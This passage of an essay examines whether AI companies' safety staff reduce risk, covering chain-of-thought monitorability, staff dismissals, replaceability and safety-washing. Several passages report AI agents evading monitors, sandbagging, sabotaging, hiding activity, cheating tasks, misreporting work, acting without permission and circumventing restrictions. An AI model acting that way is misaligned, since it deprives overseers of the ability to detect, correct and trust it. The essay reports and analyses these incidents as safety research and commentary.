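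#### The release of GPT-6 Astra

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is about how well people can monitor what a model is doing. Before a reasoning model answers, it writes out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called its chain of thought. This is one of the few places where a person or a monitoring program may see a model planning something it shouldn't. Two months before the release, models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Investigators relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

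OpenAI had built part of Astra using recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, explains that such a model runs its work through the same block of layers several times without producing text between passes, so some of its reasoning is never written out. Studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which makes them very attractive commercially when customers are complaining about prices.

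The loudest objections came from outside the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had led an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, said it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that people on both sides had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report losses of legibility.

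OpenAI disclosed in its safety overview that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI released it anyway because other tests showed it to be better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also extended monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools, which it said took significant compute.

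This defence is weakest where flags depend on the model's reasoning, because a model that leaves less evidence there may also receive fewer flags. OpenAI responds that the evasion appeared mostly when testers asked for it. That is reassuring about Astra's present tendencies, but less reassuring about a scheming model, which would evade without being asked.

It is much less clear what OpenAI's staff wanted. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a colleague's report that the model had OpenAI employees "deeply concerned". Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher whom OpenAI dismissed the following month in a separate dispute, said publicly that losing the ability to read models' reasoning was deeply worrying and that nothing good could replace it. But he also thought the decline came from the model's greater intelligence and not from its architecture, according to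 Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* Neither article mentions an employee asking OpenAI to hold the launch, though someone may have asked in private. The public evidence shows that OpenAI launched the model while staff were worried, but not that it overruled them.

Gizmodo noted that OpenAI also said it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" but did not define the limit. Without a numerical limit, a researcher who measures the next model can advise the company but cannot say that the model has failed.

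#### The German wiki

The day after the launch, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki for programmers that spring. Outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits in which agents swapped ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the site's moderator began deleting the pages, the agents made backups. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept the incident quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, according to Geo News' reprint of the Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026).

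Some investigators at OpenAI wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of such activity. Four people told Reuters that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted this. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation. It also said that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that attack, and that it had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith.

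This is closer to an overruling than the Astra launch was, because people inside the company asked for something specific and others opposed it. Reuters does not say whether the opposition succeeded. The case also casts some doubt on the idea that gathering evidence needs little support. Reading records of what agents did on a wiki would not have slowed any engineer down, but the findings could embarrass the company at a bad moment, and that alone can lead people to resist a measure.

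### Decisions that a safety concern changed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, the company gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, although it could have sold the model more widely. In June it put a model of the same class on general sale with added safeguards, so the restriction delayed the wider launch by about two months. Anthropic's leaders say publicly that they fear this kind of capability, and nothing suggests that staff had to persuade them. But staff presumably measured the hacking ability, which the leaders had to know about before they could act on it.

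It can be hard to separate changes that safety staff caused from changes that leaders wanted anyway, because staff may either persuade reluctant leaders or tell willing leaders something they would not otherwise have known. Both make a difference compared with having no safety staff. At an unconcerned developer, staff will probably have to persuade leaders to adopt an expensive remedy, but telling them about the problem may be enough if the remedy is cheap.

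OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August 2026 shows how a rule agreed in advance can help safety staff. OpenAI's risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "critical" threshold for hacking ability. On August 7 the company said that its tests could not rule out that Astra had reached that threshold, and that it would expand safety testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The policy had already settled much of the question of whether dangerous hacking ability justified a delay, so the staff who ran the tests didn't have to argue it from scratch.

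The rule was not the only influence on OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack had happened only weeks before, and the public embarrassment probably did much to persuade the company. OpenAI later said it had paused training for two weeks and adopted new security protocols because of the attack, Fortune (2026) reported. Outside experts had argued in July that the attack might already have crossed a line in the company's own risk policy, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*. A threshold helps safety staff only if someone has the authority to declare that a model has passed it.

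OpenAI went further in September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to proceed without permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was not reliable enough to release. The news broke at an awkward time, a day before the company's annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

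This is the best recorded case of safety staff changing an expensive decision. OpenAI had been aiming for an October release, so there is some evidence of what it would have done otherwise. If a company's concern is judged by what it gives up, the cancellation also counts against calling OpenAI unconcerned. But its leaders had their own reasons to cancel. They had just dealt with rogue agents over the summer, a model that misreports its work is hard to sell to businesses, and GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only weeks earlier. Rogero could add that OpenAI gave up a release, not a research programme. Zeff reports that the company will now work on making future models safer and expects them to be even more capable.

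Anthropic made a less disruptive change in October, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It reported that Claude, during evaluations and internal use, had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended access even though it called the impact minimal. The suspension probably made the tests less realistic, but it didn't delay any product that Anthropic has mentioned. Safety staff may well have proposed it, but a lawyer might have done so too, because in one case the model had sent a false tip to a police website, and the police objected to how long the company took to detect and report it.

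OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders say they take the danger seriously, changed course most readily after an incident or a failed test had made the danger hard to deny. Safety staff at an unconcerned developer could still use an incident to push for change, but they would need to have an inexpensive, low-effort measure ready beforehand, because their leaders' interest may not last long.

### Why public cases cannot be counted

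Counting the disputes that reached the press would probably overstate how often safety staff are overruled, because refusals become public more often than agreements. A researcher whose request is refused may resign and explain why, or talk to a reporter, while one who asks for two more days of testing and gets them has little reason to publicize it.

The more likely refusals are to become public compared with agreements, the more public cases overstate how often safety staff are overruled. Suppose safety staff at a company make 200 requests in a year and leaders refuse 20 of them, or 10%. If a quarter of the refusals become public but only one in sixty of the agreements, outsiders will hear of five refusals and three agreements, and the apparent refusal rate will be more than 60%. The odds of refusal among public cases are the true odds multiplied by how many times more likely a refusal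 is to become public than an agreement. Here that multiple is fifteen, which turns odds of one to nine into odds of five to three. Nobody knows the multiple for any real company, so nobody can calculate the true refusal rate from public cases.

A company could also make its safety staff look more influential than they are by publicising its concessions and keeping its refusals confidential, since cancelling a launch makes better publicity than refusing a safety request. Jain gave interviews about GPT-6.1 Astra, while the German incident came out because two outsiders went looking for signs of rogue agents.

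A count of overruled requests misses some of the safety staff's defeats. Staff who expect a refusal may never make the request, and after a few bad experiences they may ask only for what they know the leaders will accept. Their success rate then rises even though they have less influence. The count can also miss their successes, because a product manager who knows that the safety team will object to something may drop it before anyone on the team has heard of it.

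Even an accurate rate could be misleading, because requests differ so much in importance. Leaders who agree to 99 small requests and refuse to delay one dangerous launch have overruled their staff 1% of the time. If most of the risk was in that launch, the 1% figure is almost useless for judging how much protection the staff provided.

### A record that would correct for this

A company could learn how often it overrules its safety staff by logging each of their requests before deciding on it. The entry would state the request, the risk it was meant to reduce, the expected days of delay, compute use or lost revenue, and what the decision-maker planned to do before hearing the request. The decision-maker's earlier plan matters most, because it separates a leader whose mind the staff changed from one who already meant to take the precaution. Someone would then add the decision and the reason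 for it, and check six months later whether the company had done what it agreed to do.

The log would have to include routine requests, or it would reproduce the newspapers' bias. It should also include ideas that staff dropped because they expected a refusal. An outside assessor could interview both sides about a random sample of entries and publish the results by type of influence and time required, without revealing product secrets. If leaders granted nearly all the requests that took less than a day and almost none that took more than a week, the sceptics would be right about time-consuming measures and Shlegeris about quick ones.

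An unconcerned developer is unlikely to keep such a log. Keeping one takes effort, and a written list of rejected warnings would help anyone suing the company. An outside survey could recover some of this information by asking current and former safety staff, at xAI as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic, to describe the last five things they asked for and what happened to each. Asking for the last five keeps people from choosing the most dramatic. Memory would still distort the answers. People who left angry might also reply more often than people who stayed, so the survey would need to report former and current staff separately.

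## What happens when safety staff are dismissed or replaced

A company that is tired of refusing the same person's requests can dismiss that person. Sceptics often make this point by calling safety staff replaceable, but people use the word for two different claims. The first is that the company can dismiss staff who cause trouble, so they cannot insist on anything. The second, which is the strict sense of the word, is that somebody else would have done the job, so any one person's presence changes little. Either claim can be true without the other. A researcher may be easy to fire even though nobody else would take up the work, and an engineer who is hard to fire may still make little difference because the next engineer would have written much the same code.

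### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

Much of the dispute is about METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack. METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang instead helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

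A week after the news broke, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. Each also posted an account of the dismissal on X.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
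| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared such secrets, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he sent |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

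OpenAI said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

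The sharpest disagreement is about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies in real time. A written policy from before Korbak's conversations with METR would largely settle this, but as of October 9 OpenAI had not disclosed the specific violations.

Rumours have made it harder to tell what happened. On September 1 the news site The Information published an article about the design that made GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor, and some people suspected the three of leaking the story. They deny this and say the article set back their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits to such designs. They also deny a rumour that they shared a board-level memo, and say nobody at OpenAI ever raised this with them.

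There is some evidence against the simplest version of the researchers' complaint, that OpenAI fired them for their opinions. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, has said publicly that the ability to monitor models' reasoning is fragile and getting worse. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for "pacing" AI development, a term Wang had coined. If OpenAI wanted to dismiss people for such views, it could have dismissed hundreds of others. But Korbak and Balesni say the company objected to their contact with outsiders, and that claim is hardly refuted by OpenAI keeping colleagues who merely share their opinions.

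Proof that the three had broken a rule would not fully settle the matter either, because a company can enforce a rule against people it wants to lose and overlook the same conduct in others. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who did something similar. If several people had opened a message in an inbox they should no longer have been able to see, dismissing only Wang would support her account, while dismissing all of them would support OpenAI's.

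In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, one of its top safety executives. Beiermeister had opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT (CNN, 2026). OpenAI said the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation Beiermeister called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The dispute was about pornography, not takeover risk. As with Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI, outsiders know that the person objected and that the company removed them, but cannot tell whether the objection was the cause.

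Shlegeris expected the company to tolerate safety staff who do not slow their colleagues down, and nothing OpenAI has said suggests that the three people dismissed in October slowed anyone down. On either account of the dismissals, the trouble was over information. That matters for Shlegeris's ten people because safety staff who rely on outside researchers for techniques and advice have to tell those researchers something about the company's systems. Such help may therefore put their jobs at risk, even if it seems to require little compute and engineering time.

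### The chilling effect

Dismissals can change how the remaining staff behave. Korbak and colleagues argue that their own dismissals, which were abrupt and poorly explained, are "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI. They write that if conduct that was normal a month ago is now a reason for dismissal, everyone at the company has to guess what is still allowed.

This could happen even if OpenAI is right about every fact. Employees respond to what they believe about the dismissals, and many of them know only that three colleagues who dealt with outsiders or worked on safety are gone. A cautious person who doesn't know what the company forbids will probably avoid some conversations that it would have allowed. OpenAI may have had legal or privacy reasons for withholding details, but without them employees still have to guess what is allowed.

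OpenAI could lose more than the three people. If each of its roughly 200 safety staff withheld one in twenty of the concerns they would otherwise have raised, the company would lose as many warnings as if ten of them had stopped raising concerns entirely. Nobody has measured how many concerns staff actually withhold, and the three are not neutral witnesses on this question.

Similar complaints predate the dismissals. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks of human-level AI and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was fit to publish. In the summer of 2024, a group of current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who disclose risks after other channels have failed. About half of the group withheld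 their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). These accounts do not fit easily with the 2026 letter, which describes open disagreement as an integral part of working at OpenAI until the week of the dismissals. Perhaps staff could still speak freely inside the company while publishing became hard, or perhaps experiences differed between teams.

OpenAI's response partly met the researchers' requests. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations to let outside safety auditors work within the company, keep models monitorable, and support open discussion with outside researchers. The leader also denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns. The three researchers had feared that the company would use their removal as an excuse to end or narrow its work with METR. In November OpenAI announced agreements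 with four outside assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). So it did not end its work with METR, although each assessor works within an agreed scope and OpenAI can redact confidential information.

A developer could easily reduce the chilling effect by writing down what staff may tell outside organisations and who has to approve it, as the letter requests. Even strict rules would help, because staff could then say everything the rules allowed.

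### What makes staff costly to remove

Scarce skills are the most obvious protection against being dismissed or replaced. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that safety roles at leading AI companies can be very hard to fill because they require a lot of skill, a good understanding of both the risks and the technology, and sometimes many years of experience. The three researchers had such skills. Korbak had worked on training language models at Anthropic and then on finding out why Astra-class models were harder to monitor. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for misalignment, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

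But scarce skills protect staff from dismissal only if the company wants those skills. A developer that does not care about misalignment loses little it values when its only misalignment expert leaves, however hard that expert would be to replace. Safety staff there would be less likely to be dismissed if they also did something the product depended on, such as keeping its monitoring systems running, but that work would take up time they could have spent on takeover risk.

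Colleagues can also make a dismissal hard to sustain if they are willing to resign over it. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Signing a petition about pacing is a much smaller commitment, and it doesn't oblige anyone to resign if the company fires the person who coined the term. A small safety team would have to win that kind of loyalty beforehand from people whose departure would delay a product.

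Publicity caused OpenAI some embarrassment in October and may have made it more careful to keep its promises about outside evaluators, but the dismissals had already happened by the time the public heard of them. The threat of publicity can prevent a dismissal only if the company expects the person to talk. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who signed could not acknowledge that the agreements existed, 80,000 Hours notes. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry. An unconcerned developer also has less of a reputation for safety to lose, so the same headlines would hurt it less.

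A company can avoid most of these problems by changing employees' jobs instead of dismissing them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this, but nobody disputes that it assigned areas such as biology and hacking to senior staff within existing teams, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The arrangement may work well, since the people in charge are senior and report to the head of safety. A company could also use it to break up a team it finds troublesome without dismissing anyone, which would leave the press little to report.

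#### Not hiring worried people

Refusing to hire worried people is even less trouble than dismissing them, and one commenter on Shlegeris's post thought a company might start doing it. This could happen without a policy, because an interviewer who remembers an exhausting argument with the last safety researcher might prefer a candidate who seems easier to work with. Rejected applicants rarely learn the reason, so there would be no letter or public dispute.

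A complete ban on hiring people who are seriously worried about AI would be hard to carry out, because so many researchers are. If the survey Alexander cites is a guide, a company that imposed one would lose more than half of its candidates, many of whom would never have caused trouble. It could more easily reject only those with a public record of protest. Worried people who had kept quiet would still get in, and they are roughly the people Shlegeris's plan calls for. But applicants would also learn to hide their views, which would make it harder for worried staff to find one another once hired.

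If the prediction is right, a safety researcher who objects and loses may make the company less willing to hire later applicants who share those concerns. This is a reason to choose objections carefully, but a weak reason never to object, because a company gets little safety from hiring worried people if it does so only as long as they stay silent.

### Who would have done the work instead

Even if the company does not interfere with its safety staff, the difference one of them makes depends on what would have happened in the same post without that person. If a person's work provides 10 units of risk reduction a year, the gain from having that person in the post is 10 minus the risk reduction that would have happened there otherwise.

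| Without this person, the post | Value of the work done in it | Gain from this person |
|---|---|---|
| stays empty | 0 | 10 |
| goes to someone less concerned | 7 | 3 |
| goes to someone equally concerned and equally able | 10 | 0 |

The 7 in the middle row is only an example, and a less concerned person could do much worse. Someone who treats a safety evaluation as a formality might approve a model that would have failed an honest test. If that approval did 2 units of harm, the gain from having the more careful person instead would be 12 units, which is more than the gain over leaving the post empty.

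People rarely know in advance which case applies, but they can weight each case by its probability. If there is a 50% chance that the post stays empty, a 40% chance that it goes to someone less concerned and a 10% chance that it goes to an equal, the expected gain is 5 + 1.2 + 0 = 6.2 units.

When a safety researcher leaves an unconcerned developer, the post seems more likely to stay empty or go to someone less concerned, because the company has no strong wish to fill it well. xAI's record somewhat supports this, since outside reviewers still saw no meaningful safety team there seven months after the December 2025 departures. A company that cares more about safety would probably look for a good successor, so the same researcher might make less difference there.

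Reorganisations like OpenAI's fall between the cases in the table. When senior staff take over a team's duties on top of their own, the work continues, but its value depends on how many hours they can spare.

The table also leaves out the work people would do elsewhere. Whoever does not take the job may do safety work at another organisation. Suppose that outside work would be worth 5 units from the first person and 4 from the next candidate. If the first person takes the job, the total is 10 plus 4, or 14. If the next candidate takes it, the total is 7 plus 5, or 12. The gain from the first person taking the job is then 2 units instead of 3. If the post would otherwise have stayed empty, the first person contributes 10 units at the company instead of 5 outside it, so the gain is 5. A person with a good alternative therefore has less reason to accept a post that somebody nearly as good is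 waiting to fill.

An applicant can find out some of this by asking how long the post has been vacant, whether there is a strong second candidate, and what happened to the last person's duties. The answers will not be precise enough to support scores like 7 or 4, but if a post has been vacant for a year, an equally good candidate is unlikely to be available.

### Where the work itself does harm

80,000 Hours thinks the replaceability argument, that another applicant would do the same job anyway, isn't that strong. People most often use it as an excuse when they suspect that a job at an AI company is somewhat harmful.

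Hiring is imperfect, but a job offer suggests that the company expects the chosen candidate to do the job better than the next applicant. If the work is harmful, doing it better means doing more harm. For example, if an able person would do 10 units of harm in a year and the next hire would do 7, the able person adds 3 units by taking the job. The added harm grows with the difference in ability between the two.

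AI companies also pay high salaries and hire fast, which suggests that they are short of talent. Such a company may hire everyone who is good enough, so a person who declines a job would not be replaced. In that case, taking the job in the example would add all 10 units of harm. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to treat as an important factor.

The shortage of talent may not extend to safety posts at an unconcerned developer. Such a company may want as many engineers as it can get but fund only five safety researchers. An engineer who joins would then add to the company's total engineering work, while a safety researcher who joins would mostly take a post that another would have filled. The excuse that someone else would take the job anyway is therefore weakest for engineers, who are the most likely to need it.

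80,000 Hours' last reason is that, by common-sense morality, people have a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if it would get done anyway. In Bernard Williams's classic test of this idea, George, a chemist, could take a weapons job to keep it from someone more zealous.

### MacAskill on career choice

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, argued that many people would do more good by taking a highly paid job and donating much of the salary than by working for a charity. A charity that loses a good applicant can usually hire another who is nearly as good, whereas whoever else took the highly paid job would probably not have donated the money. MacAskill applied this reasoning about replaceability even to some morally controversial careers, arguing that much of the harm would happen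 whoever held the job.

A worried engineer in an ordinary job at an AI company resembles MacAskill's donor. Someone else would do most of the engineering anyway, so the engineer makes a difference by contributing something extra that the next hire would not, such as insisting that the company keep proper records of what its AI agents do. Whether this outweighs the harm from the ordinary work depends on how replaceable the engineer is. If the ordinary work does 10 units of harm and the next hire's would do 7, the engineer adds 3 units of harm, and an extra contribution worth 5 leaves a net gain of 2. If the company would have had to leave the job unfilled, the engineer adds all 10 units, and the same contribution leaves a net loss of 5.

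The doubts raised by 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill helped to start, are therefore in effect a reply to this part of the argument. A donor can at least count the money given away, whereas the engineer has to estimate both the harm and the contribution. The engineer's salary also makes it tempting to estimate them in the job's favour.

### What replaceability implies for staying or leaving

How easily a person can be replaced affects how much their decision to stay or leave matters, but which choice is better depends on whether the work reduces risk. If an equally good successor is waiting, a safety researcher can leave without much loss, and someone in a harmful job can stay without adding much harm. If nobody would fill the post, either decision has its full effect. So a person cannot consistently claim to be irreplaceable when counting the good their job does and replaceable when counting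 the harm, unless the good and the harm come from different parts of the work.

People whose work does reduce takeover risk are probably hardest to replace at the unconcerned developer, which favours staying, but that company also has the least reason to keep them. For example, someone who reduces risk by 10 units a year and lasts one year contributes 10, while someone who reduces it by 3 units a year at a more tolerant company and lasts five years contributes 15. Staff who expect a short stay can contribute more by choosing work that will remain useful after they leave, such as a monitor that another team has agreed to maintain, over a study that only they understand and may leave half-finished.

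## Whether safety staff make a company look safer than it is

An unconcerned developer may want to keep its safety staff even if it ignores all their advice, because it can cite them as evidence that it is careful. Sceptics fear that outsiders will be reassured and demand less of the company. If so, the staff's presence alone could do harm, even if they are good at their jobs.

### From greenwashing to safety-washing

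Safety-washing means creating an impression of safety that a company's conduct does not support, whether or not anyone intends it. The word comes from "greenwashing", which Jay Westerveld coined after concluding that businesses making showy environmental gestures, such as hotels asking guests to reuse towels, often did so to raise profits. Harcourt's *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* traces "ethics-washing", a similar charge against superficial AI ethics, back through greenwashing to "whitewashing". *Safetywashing*, a post about AI alignment, proposed the newer word in 2022, though a commenter remembered hearing it often among AI ethics researchers in 2018. Some researchers also use it for a different problem, safety benchmarks that mostly track a model's general capabilities.

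The post's main example is a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. According to the post, Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. But *Safetywashing* also acknowledges that greenwashing often does some good, and that some of the people who put up the hotel signs sincerely care. A safety team at an AI company could likewise be sincere and useful while the publicity about it misleads people.

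*Beware safety-washing*, a post from January 2023, lists several ways an AI company can overstate its concern. In one, which is close to how sceptics see safety staff, the company starts or enlarges a safety team and features it in the media, but doesn't give it much power.

A company that safety-washes may have hired its safety team for show, intending to deceive people. The public can also get the wrong impression without anyone lying. The team and the press office may both believe in the team's work while the company's leaders turn down its requests. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got far less computing power than the company had promised, which fits this description whatever OpenAI intended when it made the promise. If a team does lower risk and the company describes it accurately, that isn't safety-washing, although outsiders could still be more reassured than the facts justify.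 Safety staff have limited control over which of these situations they are in, because other people write the publicity.

Safety-washing is harder to prove than greenwashing. A comment on *Beware safety-washing* points out that anyone can check a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. This is a fair objection to calling a research agenda safety-washing just because one disagrees with it. It matters less when a company has made a specific promise, because outsiders don't need to know what would make AI safe to check whether the company kept it.

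### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the objection to safety staff goes like this:

1. The company employs safety staff.
2. Outsiders hear about them and infer that the company is careful.
3. Regulators, recruits, customers or investors therefore press the company less than they otherwise would.
4. Under less pressure the company takes more risk, and the extra risk is greater than the risk the staff remove.

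Whether safety staff do net harm by making a company look safer depends on how much they weaken outside pressure and how much their own work reduces the risk. Suppose outside pressure would have cut takeover risk by *q* percentage points, the staff's presence removes a fraction *f* of that effect, and their own work cuts the risk by *s* points. They do net harm when *f* × *q* is greater than *s*. As an invented example, suppose their work cuts the risk by half a point. If pressure would have cut it by 4 points, the staff do net harm once they weaken that effect by more than an eighth. If pressure would have cut it by only 1 point, they would have to weaken the effect by more than half. The objection is therefore stronger the more outside pressure could have changed the company.

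A company can truthfully say "we have a safety team" whether the team has three members or thirteen, so the first few hires probably provide most of the reassurance, though later hires still add to the safety work. A worried engineer with an ordinary job title, like some of the people in Shlegeris's scenario, provides hardly any reassurance, because nobody outside the company knows that the engineer is worried.

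### Ellen's argument and Shiller's reply

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that a technical safety researcher does harm in expectation by working at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. His first three reasons are that safety methods cannot catch up with systems that other engineers keep making more complex, that safety research feeds into more capable products, and that competition pushes companies away from what their staff signed up for. His fourth is safety-washing. He claims that "looking serious" about safety helps the companies recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and market to consumers. In an earlier letter to 80,000 Hours, he wrote that they could also use it to avoid stricter safety mandates.

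Ellen supports some safety work. In other industries, he says, engineers start by narrowing who will use a machine, where, and for what. He would welcome employees who did this at an AI company, but he expects leaders to refuse because they want systems that anyone can use for anything. He calls a safety job close to ceremonial when the person doing it cannot hope to keep up with the rest of the company. He would prefer that companies leave such jobs unfilled and admit they are scaling recklessly, though he doesn't expect them to.

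The philosopher Derek Shiller replied that safety researchers with other good options should prefer not to take a purely ceremonial job, but that safety research at the big companies is far from obviously ceremonial. Shiller also thought even a ceremonial job could be useful, because someone in it can keep track of what the company is doing and use that knowledge later. Capabilities researchers may take the danger more seriously if they have lunch every day with a colleague who worries about it. An employee can blow the whistle on flagrant recklessness, or at least leave a written record of concerns, and will already be in place if the company's internal politics change.

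Ellen considered whistleblowing the deciding issue. He wrote that if some employees exposed current malpractice, he would keep some hope that having safety researchers at these companies was good on balance. If none ever did, he could not see when employees would resist.

The record since then gives Shiller some support. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The warnings did not prevent the hacking, so Ellen can fairly call them ineffective. But the newspaper could report this only because somebody inside had given the warnings. Jan Leike's resignation and the letter from the three researchers OpenAI dismissed also damaged the company's reputation for safety in a way that no outsider could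 have. Safety staff can later take away the credibility they gave a company. A company that never had any safety staff would avoid that embarrassment, which may be part of why so little is public about how xAI handles misalignment.

Another commenter on Ellen's post made the replaceability argument. Someone less skilled and less motivated would take the job, and the safety-washing would still happen, "just marginally less effectively". Ellen wrote that he would rather see less talented, "sketchy-looking" people join. A visibly poor safety team would give outsiders a more accurate idea of the company, but it would also do worse safety work, which is the commenter's point. Which argument is stronger depends on how *f* × *q* compares with *s*.

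Ellen also rejects judging one person's decision alone. He wants 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to stop recommending jobs at these companies, so that a whole community learns to see the work as harmful. One researcher declining a job does almost nothing to change how others see the company, but several hundred publicly refusing might. This argument supports organising a boycott more than it supports declining an offer when no boycott exists. It also fits the companies Ellen names better than a developer like xAI, which seems to care less about winning over people who worry about the risk. The objection applies most strongly to a developer that ignores the danger but works hard on its image.

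### Evidence on public trust, hiring and money

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a safety team makes people trust an AI company more. In the writing on safety-washing, the closest evidence is about food. *Beware safety-washing* cites a national survey by C.O.nxt, a food marketing firm, in which claims about animal welfare and "natural" production on packaging increased the intent to buy for over half of consumers. The survey measured only what people said they would do. Shoppers also see those labels as they choose, whereas most chatbot users have never read anything about the developer's safety team. Researchers could run a direct experiment cheaply by giving people two descriptions of an AI company that differed only in whether it had a ten-person safety team, then asking how strictly the government should regulate it.

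There is some evidence that even people close to the field overestimate how much oversight exists. METR staff once published a post to correct the belief that METR had official oversight of all the leading companies and would raise the alarm if anything really concerning happened. They worried about accidentally contributing to safety-washing. METR is an outside evaluator rather than a company's own safety team, but people who held this belief were likewise inferring effective oversight from the presence of careful people.

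The Future of Life Institute's reviewers knew that OpenAI and Anthropic had safety teams and still graded both companies poorly on loss of control. A company's safety staff are therefore more likely to give a false impression of safety to people who don't look closely, such as customers and busy legislators, than to specialists.

Ellen's main evidence about recruitment is the 80,000 Hours job board, which listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, some of them in ordinary engineering or product work, as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. It described Anthropic as a safety and research company. Ellen guessed that more than half of the readers knew little about the possible problems with working there. After he complained, 80,000 Hours removed one listing, which looked more focused on capabilities than it had at first. It kept the others, replying that working at these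 companies, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers. Another commenter asked whether such recommendations give the companies a "halo effect", making them look better because 80,000 Hours is well regarded.

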